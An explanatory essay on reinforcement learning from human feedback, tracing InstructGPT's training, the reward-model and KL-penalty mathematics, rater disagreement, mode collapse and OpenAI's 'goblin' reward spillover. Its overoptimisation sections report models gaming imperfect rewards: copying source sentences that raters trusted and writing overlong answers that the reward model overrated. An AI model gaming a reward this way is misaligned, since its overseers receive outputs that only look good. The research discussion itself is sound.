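# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and the Success of GPT-3

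## GPT-3 and the idea of training on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to produce text people tend to prefer. People compare the model's outputs, a second network learns to predict which output they will choose, and further training pushes the language model toward outputs that the second network scores highly. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and named the resulting models InstructGPT. RLHF later became famous through ChatGPT, and Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the method with enabling ChatGPT's success. GPT-3 is a good place to test this causal claim because OpenAI published comparisons of the model with and without the extra training.

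### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some opening text (the prompt), it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For the prompt "The frog jumped into the", the probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

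| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| pond | 0.52 |
| water | 0.24 |
| lake | 0.08 |
| river | 0.05 |
| bucket | 0.02 |
| all other tokens together | 0.09 |

A program then draws one token at random, in proportion to these probabilities. Over a hundred runs, about 52 would continue with "pond" and about two with "bucket". The program adds the token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a full stop has probability 0.6 after "pond", the output begins with "pond" and a full stop about 31% of the time (0.52 × 0.6). The probabilities of all possible outputs for a prompt make up the model's sampling distribution. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues,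 2019) likewise defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens.

The probabilities come from training on existing text. At each position in a document, the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to give the token that came next a higher probability. A model with only this training is called a base model. Its probabilities reflect patterns in human writing, including unwanted ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, compared the probabilities the model gave to male and female words after openings such as "The detective was a". Male words were more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations tested. Adding "competent" before the occupation shifted the probabilities further toward male words, with the average log ratio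 of female to male probability going from −1.11 to −2.14.

Prompting therefore changes the sampling distribution without changing the model, and a single added word can change it a good deal. RLHF is a kind of fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller and more specific set of data. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it shifts the distribution for every prompt.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor assistant

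OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that uses all of its parameters for every token, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the training mix, a second collection of web pages made up 22%, and the rest came from books and English-language Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune the model. They described a task in the prompt, often with worked examples, and had the model continue the text.

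On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no worked examples in the prompt and 41.5% with as many as would fit, typically between 10 and 100. The parameters were the same in both cases, and the examples could not have supplied the answers to the test questions. GPT-3 must already have been able to produce many of those answers, but their probability was too low for them to appear when the prompt contained only the question.

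Most people who want help from a computer write a request, without examples, and expect a result. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that describes InstructGPT, shows how GPT-3 can fail to provide one. When prompted in French to write a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, also in French, about a child curious about the games of the gods, a young man who has an adventure in a distant era, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT wrote a story in which a lost and exhausted frog jumps into a time machine and sets off through the sloping streets of an ancient city.

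When GPT-3 responds to a request for a story with more writing exercises, the output is a reasonable prediction, because such requests often appear on web pages alongside similar ones, for example in a list of exercises. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

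The frog is only one example, and the researchers picked the prompt to illustrate the difference, though they did not pick among the outputs. They add that GPT-3 can manage such tasks with more careful prompting. A second example of theirs is more informative because it comes with a rate. Asked what a certain list does in a short piece of computer code, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as if writing an exam. On repeated draws, however, it answered the question about half the time. An answer was already well within GPT-3's sampling distribution, and it competed there with exam papers and whatever else might follow such a question on the web. (InstructGPT did answer, not quite correctly.)

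Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, wrote in 2020 that its training objective weights every token equally, regardless of importance. They also suggested that a useful assistant might be better thought of as taking actions toward a goal than as making predictions. They expected pure prediction to hit limits and listed learning the objective from humans and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning among other remedies.

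Making the model larger does not remove the problem. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a later base model with more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3. It completed the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model with RLHF and other fine-tuning gave the name and the dates of office, then stopped.

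### Learning from comparisons, 2017 to 2020

The method that OpenAI applied to GPT-3 grew out of work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behaviours that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or capture in a scoring rule. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and in Qbert the system never got past the first level. Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to OpenAI's language models in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. People picked the best of four continuations of a book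 passage, and 5,000 choices were enough to teach the model either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. For both styles, people preferred the result to the untuned model's text at least 86% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, first training a model to imitate existing summaries and then training it on comparisons. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), human judges preferred the resulting summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the same procedure to GPT-3, extending it from a single task to the whole range of requests that OpenAI's customers were making.

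All of these projects asked people to choose between outputs. Christiano and colleagues had found that people compare two clips far more consistently than they can score one, and Ziegler's team found the same with text. But a choice doesn't record the reason for it, and this caused trouble in the 2019 experiments. After 60,000 comparisons, the summarization models that Ziegler and colleagues had trained had become what they call "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Raters preferred these outputs even to summaries written by humans. The researchers had told the raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and some raters seem to have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The training worked in the sense that it produced what people rewarded, but it is less clear whether it produced good summaries.

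### The three steps applied to GPT-3

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as raters. A rater here is anyone paid to write, compare or score model outputs; OpenAI's papers call them labelers. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, and the raters wrote the rest. The work then had three steps.

1. **Demonstrations.** Raters wrote good answers to prompts. For a request like the one about the frog, a demonstration would simply be a frog story. GPT-3 then trained on these answers, for about 13,000 prompts, in much the same way as it had trained on web pages, by learning to predict the next token. The name for this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the new training text an answer always follows a request, so after SFT an answer is the likely continuation.

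2. **Reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, raters ranked sets of between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A separate network with 6 billion parameters learned from these rankings to take in a prompt and an output and return a single number, higher for outputs that raters would rank higher. This network is the reward model. It stands in for the raters, who could never read all the text that the last step generates.

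3. **Reinforcement learning.** The SFT model generated outputs for about 31,000 further prompts, this time with no human answers attached, and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then changed the language model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs became more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A further term, the KL penalty, put a cost on moving the sampling distribution away from that of the SFT model. Without some such brake, the language model can drift toward text that scores well only because the reward model misjudges it.

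Strictly speaking, RLHF covers only the second and third steps, and SFT prepares the model for them. Lambert explains that SFT moves the model, token by token, toward one particular text that somebody wrote, while RLHF works on whole responses, using ratings that carry information about which responses are better and which to avoid. The two are easy to confuse because InstructGPT had both kinds of training, so any comparison of it with plain GPT-3 measures their combined effect. Distinguishing them is even harder with current models because, as Lambert describes, developers add further stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

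All three steps took little computation compared with GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues report that the original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations a second). Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and the reinforcement learning took 60, under 2% of the original figure. More than 96% of the fine-tuning data was in English, so InstructGPT's ability to tell a frog story in French must come almost entirely from GPT-3. The researchers noticed, though, that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

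In the third step, the language model trains on text it generated itself, so some people describe RLHF as training the model's hallucinations. In the narrow sense, a hallucination is an output that states false or unsupported information as fact. In the broad sense, every output sampled from a language model is a hallucination, whether true or false, because the model generates them all the same way.

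What does RLHF do to the sampling distribution? Is "training hallucinations" a good description of RLHF? Did RLHF make GPT-3 better, or only more appealing to the people who rated its outputs?

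## How RLHF changes the outputs a model samples

OpenAI trained InstructGPT by optimising one formula for the reward model and another for the language model. Under a few simplifying assumptions, the second formula has an exact solution, which gives each output's new probability in terms of its old probability and its reward. Real training runs differ from this solution, and researchers have measured several of the differences.

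### Fitting the reward model

Before any reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues did supervised fine-tuning (SFT), making 16 passes over the raters' demonstrations. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which is usually a reason to stop training. They continued because raters preferred the outputs of the longer-trained models, which also scored higher on the reward model. They used the reward model's scores to pick the final SFT model.

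The reward model learned from the raters' rankings. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine, so the 33,000 or so rankings imply somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The reward model started as an SFT model. The researchers removed its last layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the network to output a single number instead. They kept it at 6 billion parameters partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable. The training minimised this quantity:

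loss(θ) = −1/(K choose 2) · E_D [ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y_w is the output in a pair that the rater ranked higher, and y_l is the one ranked lower. The reward model, with parameters θ, gives output y for prompt x the score r_θ(x, y). E_D is the average over the dataset D of comparisons, and "K choose 2" is the number of pairs in a ranking of K outputs. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability.

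The loss treats σ of the score gap as the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring output. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the preferred output 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Because confident mistakes add a lot to the loss, training removes them first where it can.

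The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged 0. They also found that when they shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each output appeared in as many as eight pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt at once.

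### Training the language model against it

The reinforcement learning step maximised this objective:

objective(φ) = E [ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_φ(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E_pretrain [ log π_φ(x) ]

The language model being trained has parameters φ and gives output y the probability π_φ(y|x) after prompt x. The SFT model, which stays fixed, gives the same output the probability π_SFT(y|x). The first average is over customers' prompts and the outputs that the model being trained has just sampled for those prompts.

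The term with β is the KL penalty. If the new model gives an output twice the probability that the SFT model gives it, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.69, and the output's reward falls by 0.69β. The average of this logarithm over the new model's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. A larger β penalizes the same divergence more heavily. OpenAI's program applied the penalty at each token, and these penalties add up to the same total for a complete output.

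In the last term, x is a passage of the kind of text that GPT-3 was originally trained on, and γ sets the weight given to the model's ability to predict such text. The researchers added this term because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's performance on standard language tests. They tried models without the term (γ = 0), which they call PPO, and models with it, which they call PPO-ptx. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

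RLHF maximises the average reward over a model's possible outputs, which are too numerous to list, so it learns from samples. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest method. The model samples an output, the output's reward is computed, and an update raises the logarithm of the output's probability in proportion to that reward. Usually a baseline, such as the average reward, is subtracted first, so that outputs with below-average rewards become less likely. PPO refines this method by using another network to estimate the expected reward and by limiting updates that would change the model too much at once. In InstructGPT, this network was initialised from the reward model. Both methods reward only the outputs that the model samples, so a good output that is never sampled earns no reward.

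### The ideal solution

To solve the objective, set γ to 0, take a single prompt, and suppose that the model could adopt any distribution over outputs at all. Leaving out x, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_SFT(y) )

where the sums run over all possible outputs. Now define a new distribution t by

t(y) = π_SFT(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where exp(z) means e to the power z, and Z is the sum of π_SFT(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for the reward gives r(y) = β log( t(y)/π_SFT(y) ) + β log Z. When this expression replaces r(y) in J, the SFT probabilities cancel and leave

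J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / t(y) )

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and t, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. J is therefore largest when π = t. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned this solution in 2019 without deriving it, and Korbak and colleagues gave the proof above.

In words, the new probability of an output is proportional to its SFT probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose the SFT model has only three possible responses to a request for a story about a frog (the numbers are invented):

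| Output | SFT probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 | New probability, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a bare plot outline | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 | under 0.001 |
| B: a competent story | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | under 0.001 |
| C: a lively story | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | over 0.999 |

Setting β = 1 multiplies the three SFT probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, giving 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the new probabilities. At β = 0.5 the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6.

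The multipliers reflect raters' preferences, because the reward model's loss ties score gaps to raters' choices. If B scores 1 point higher than A, raters would choose B over A with odds of about 2.72 to 1. The SFT model produces A twice as often as B. At β = 1, the new ratio of B to A is the old ratio times the raters' odds, or 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36. Halving β squares the odds in this calculation. A small β therefore makes the model almost always produce B rather than A, even if raters only mildly prefer B.

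Researchers do use small values of β. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained with β = 0.05, a value they took from earlier work on summaries. At that setting, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by e^20, or about 485 million. The probability need not concentrate on a single response, since a real prompt has an astronomical number of possible responses, each with a minute probability. But the ideal solution is then very far from the SFT model, and a training run of ordinary length may never reach it.

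### What follows from the formula

On this account, RLHF reweights outputs that the model could already produce. An output with an SFT probability of zero would stay at zero. Language models never give a text a probability of exactly zero, so in principle RLHF could make any output likely. But raising an output from one in a billion to roughly even odds would require a reward about 21β higher than that of the alternatives, and the model would have to sample the output before it could be rewarded. The code question fits this account, because GPT-3 already answered it about half the time before any fine-tuning, and the probability of such an answer needs only a modest multiplier.

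The change is larger than the word "reweighting" may suggest. The model builds an output from hundreds of token choices, and an update that makes one kind of choice more likely affects the probability of every text that contains it, including texts the model has never sampled. Over thousands of updates, writing that was very rare can become common.

An output's new probability is determined by its SFT probability, its reward and β. If A, B and C were answers to a history question and C contained an invented date, the calculation would be the same. Whether an output is true can affect its probability only indirectly, either because the SFT model already assigns higher probability to true statements than to false ones or because the raters notice falsehoods and mark them down.

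The table also shows that the KL penalty keeps the model from putting all its probability on one output. As β shrinks toward zero, the output with the highest reward takes all the probability, even if its reward is only 0.01 higher than the next. With a substantial β, the penalty for this outweighs the gain in reward. At β = 1, a model that always produced C would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The unchanged SFT model would score 0.50, and the optimum scores 0.77.

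### Maximising a reward or matching a distribution

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the collapse that happens without a penalty. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If C really were the best frog story, the model would learn to write only C, and few people would want such a model. A model that keeps a full distribution can give different people different stories, and the spread of its answers also carries information about how certain it is. Pure reward maximisation doesn't account for either benefit, because any probability left on the second-best output lowers the expected reward.

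Their alternative is to treat t as the goal and training as a way of approaching it. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives each possibility a probability, multiplies each probability by how well that possibility fits some evidence, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for t has this form, with the SFT model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the measure of fit. Training then moves the model toward what the SFT model would write, given that raters like the result.

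Viewing RLHF as a way to approximate a target distribution separates two ways it can fail. The target can be wrong because the reward doesn't match what people want, or training can fall short of a good target. This view also covers methods that involve no training. For example, a program can approximate a target distribution by drawing outputs from the original model and discarding the unacceptable ones, though this requires more sampling.

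The two descriptions may not really differ, since the derivation shows that they have the same optimum. Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF works because it matches a target distribution. They say that reinforcement learning without a KL term degrades a model's text, while methods that match a target distribution without maximising any reward do about as well as RLHF. They concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. It also doesn't explain why, in published RLHF runs, the average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

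In their paper on distribution matching, Korbak and colleagues note that nobody directly chooses the distribution RLHF aims for. It emerges from the reward and from a coefficient β that has no clear meaning of its own. A reward also scores one output at a time, so it cannot specify what the whole distribution should look like. For example, GPT-3 leaned toward male words for most occupations, and a developer might want half of its fictional detectives to be women. No single story can meet or violate that goal, so scoring each story separately cannot capture it. Methods that match an explicit target distribution can include this kind of goal.

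### Too much optimisation

The ideal solution takes the reward as given, but in practice the reward model makes errors, and the formula magnifies them. If the reward model overrates an output by 1 point, the output's weight is multiplied by 2.72 at β = 1 and by 7.39 at β = 0.5.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from overoptimization using GPT-3 models and the InstructGPT prompts. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels, then trained the language model against a proxy. At every stage they could compare the proxy's score with the gold score.

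The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with the curve

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. (The original uses α and β for the constants, and that β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) A little calculus puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The curve returns to zero when d is e times as large, which means that at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, the model would be no better than when it started, by the gold standard, even though its proxy score would be higher than ever. The formula is a fit to data and has no theory behind it. Gao and colleagues note that it probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

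The researchers tested a related curve more severely using best-of-n sampling. In this method, the model produces n outputs and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without training the language model. They chose the curve R(d) = d(a − bd) using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve predicted the results well.

Two mechanisms help explain why gains in true quality slow and then reverse as the proxy score rises. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus random noise. Choosing outputs with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happened to raise the score. If quality and noise vary equally, half of the apparent improvement comes from noise. This mechanism slows the real gains but cannot reverse them. Gao and colleagues suggest that an actual decline comes from outputs unlike any the reward model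 was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after length stops helping. They had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

Larger proxy reward models were less prone to overoptimisation, as were those trained on more data, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they were barely better than chance. A larger language model didn't overoptimise sooner, as the gold scores of the 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter models peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

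The KL penalty result is harder to reconcile with the theory. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their runs, and the gold score still improved for a while before it declined. Adding a penalty kept the model from moving as far, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. In their setting, the penalty worked like stopping training early, though they warn that this finding may depend on the training settings. If it holds, stopping training early can also prevent collapse, which weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that the penalty is the source of RLHF's success.

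The experiment probably understates the problem because the gold model, which stands in for human raters, has the same architecture as the proxies. The experiment also misses cases in which raters themselves choose an output that only looks good.

Some newer methods, known as direct alignment algorithms, train the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They also overoptimise, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Gao's curve fitted these results, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall in quality.

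The other extension concerns data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how far a model can safely move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. In their mathematical model, the quality of possible responses follows a bell curve, and the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either log M or the permitted KL divergence, whichever is smaller. The dependence on divergence explains the regularity that the Bayesian view did not. If the rewards of the SFT model's outputs have a standard deviation of σ, the ideal solution shifts their average by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ times the square root of twice the divergence, so doubling the gain requires four times the divergence.

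The effect of more data is less encouraging, because going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues checked the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, 1,000 prompts and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Like Gao's team, they used a reward model in place of people.

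### Fewer kinds of output

Moving probability toward high-scoring outputs should make a model's responses more alike, and Kirk and colleagues measured by how much. They fine-tuned two versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, one with SFT alone and the other with SFT followed by RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The researchers scored each set of 16 for variety in wording, for variety in meaning (by comparing numerical representations of the summaries) and for how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another.

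The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. The two models did not differ on the measure of contradiction and implication. The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike, though this gap was much smaller. Kirk and colleagues take this second gap as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF can pull a model toward one style whatever the prompt, an effect known as mode collapse. The idea had circulated since 2022, partly because of the behaviour of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that people wrongly believed was trained with RLHF.

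The reward model does not seem to be the only cause of the lost diversity. When the researchers used it to choose the best of 16 SFT outputs, summaries of different posts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's. The evidence is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. In early tests on general instructions, which are closer to what InstructGPT does, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity, but they suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, do not work on long answers. The loss is therefore well established for summaries but uncertain for the kind of request that GPT-3's customers were making. RLHF also had a benefit, since GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the RLHF model's outputs above the SFT model's on both tasks.

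Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty reduced diversity further, along with performance. In theory it should have increased diversity, because a larger β moves the ideal solution closer to the more varied SFT model. They do not explain the result, but it means that at some settings of β their trained models were not close to the ideal solution.

Even a perfect solution to the training objective may be narrow. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty leaves every output with some probability, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The proof is sound, but the guarantee is weak because that probability can be tiny. In the table above, output A keeps a probability of about one in 80 million at β = 0.1. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue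 that common settings define a target distribution that is narrow to begin with, so better training would only bring the model closer to it.

The problem is clearest when two answers have equal rewards. If the SFT model produces one a hundred times as often as the other, the formula preserves that ratio for every value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues propose rescaling the rewards so that the target distribution gives substantial probability to all high-scoring kinds of output, and they report gains in both diversity and performance.

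Another cause is that the network may be unable to represent the target distribution exactly, so training can only produce one that the network can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how β affects which distribution training favors when outputs simply pass or fail. Two distributions are compared on their closeness to the original model and their pass rates, with the difference in pass rates multiplied by 1/β. When β is small, a slightly higher pass rate outweighs any amount of lost variety. SFT may also reduce a model's variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the diversity of individual token predictions and on that of complete outputs.

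### Rewards that spread to other prompts

The formula for t applies to each prompt separately, so rewarding outputs to one prompt should not change the outputs to any other. But a real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change made for one prompt can also affect the outputs to others.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its outputs for verbal tics. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that "goblin" was concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose at the time, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5%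 of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of other ChatGPT responses.

The instructions alone could have explained some of this, so OpenAI examined the training. One reward signal was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When the company compared outputs to the same problem, it found that this signal tended to score those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Nobody had intended this, but creatures happened to appear in the kind of writing the signal rewarded, much as copied sentences happened to appear in the summaries that raters had trusted in 2019.

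OpenAI had applied the reward only to outputs with the Nerdy instructions, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without them. The company concludes that the habit transferred. It also describes a loop that could strengthen the habit. Rewarded outputs contain the tic, the model produces it more often, some of those outputs become examples for later supervised fine-tuning, and the next model starts out already likely to produce it. In the formula, this means the reward from one round raises the SFT probabilities for the next. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

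The goblins are more direct evidence about training on rewards in general than about raters. OpenAI describes the Nerdy signal only as one designed to encourage the personality, and its training now involves much more than a single reward model fitted to rankings. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes the company's summary, in which supervised fine-tuning uses ideal responses "written by humans or existing models" and reinforcement learning uses rewards from a variety of sources.

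OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added a prompt instruction not to mention goblins.

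## Whose approval is averaged and what raters reward

People often say that RLHF makes a model's outputs acceptable on average, which involves three averages. The training objective averages the reward over the outputs the model samples for each prompt and over the prompts in the training set. The reward also averages over people, because it comes from a network fitted to the choices of many raters.

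### Outputs and prompts

A model can earn a high average reward even if it occasionally gives very bad answers. Suppose a model's ordinary answers to medical questions score 1 and its dangerous answers score −4. The 5-point gap means that raters would choose the ordinary answer 99.3% of the time. If one answer in a hundred is dangerous, the average reward is 0.95. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the objective ranks this model above a blander one that never gives a dangerous answer and always scores 0.9.

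Training makes low-scoring answers less likely. In the ideal solution at β = 1, scoring a dangerous answer 5 points below a safe one divides its odds relative to the safe one by about 148. But this works only if the reward model gives dangerous answers low scores, and it learns from comparisons that seldom contain any. Ouyang and colleagues had raters flag outputs that contained violent content, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected group. Raters used these flags too rarely to show statistically significant differences between the models.

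Rare failures matter more as the number of users grows. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025. If each person received one answer a week, a fault in one answer per million would reach 500 people every week.

The average over prompts gives common requests the most weight. For InstructGPT, 45.6% of the customer prompts used for the reward model asked for a piece of writing, while 1.9% asked the model to extract information from a text. The customers were an unusual group, since OpenAI admitted most of them from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Rare prompts have little influence on the average, so the model can handle them badly without losing much reward. When the researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe this helps the brain come out of its altered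 state, but added that no hard evidence supported the theories. The researchers suspect that it accepted the premise because few training prompts contained false premises.

### Raters who disagree

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The reward model fits this best with a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the SFT model produces A and B equally often, the ideal solution gives these probabilities:

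| β | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | about 1 in 23 million |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the split among the raters. At β = 0.2, the minority's answer almost disappears, although 30% of the raters still prefer it. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. At that value, even a 51–49 split would give the majority's answer a probability of 88%, if training reached the ideal solution. Real training runs usually stop well short of that solution, so these figures show the direction of the effect but overstate its size.

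A 70–30 split between answers A and B can also arise in different ways. Every rater may find the two answers nearly equal and pick A 70% of the time, or 70% of raters may always want A and 30% always want B. In the second case, losing B leaves 30% of raters without the answer they want. The reward model can't distinguish these cases because its input includes the prompt and the answer but not the rater's identity.

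Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context" and prove that it leads the reward model to rank outputs by their Borda count. This score from voting theory is, in this setting, the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers an output to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can fit any set of scores, and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. The result holds because, at the best fit, each output's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches its actual average win rate, so outputs with higher average win rates get higher scores.

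The Borda count follows the majority when there are two outputs, but it may not when there are more. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three frog stories in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Story A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6. Story B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 0.7. The reward model scores B highest, although most raters prefer A. B might be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but this scoring method gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like B least, B's average would drop to 0.4 and A would win. Paid contractors have little to gain from doing this, but people with a stake in what a chatbot tells the public might have more.

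The Borda count also ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grants makes the well-off 80% worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 10 units each. The average benefit is 1.2 units, so the chatbot should mention them. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving them out, and if the model starts out mentioning them half the time, the ideal solution at β = 0.2 would mention them in about one in a thousand answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. They add that ignoring intensity also has advantages, because giving extra weight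 to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

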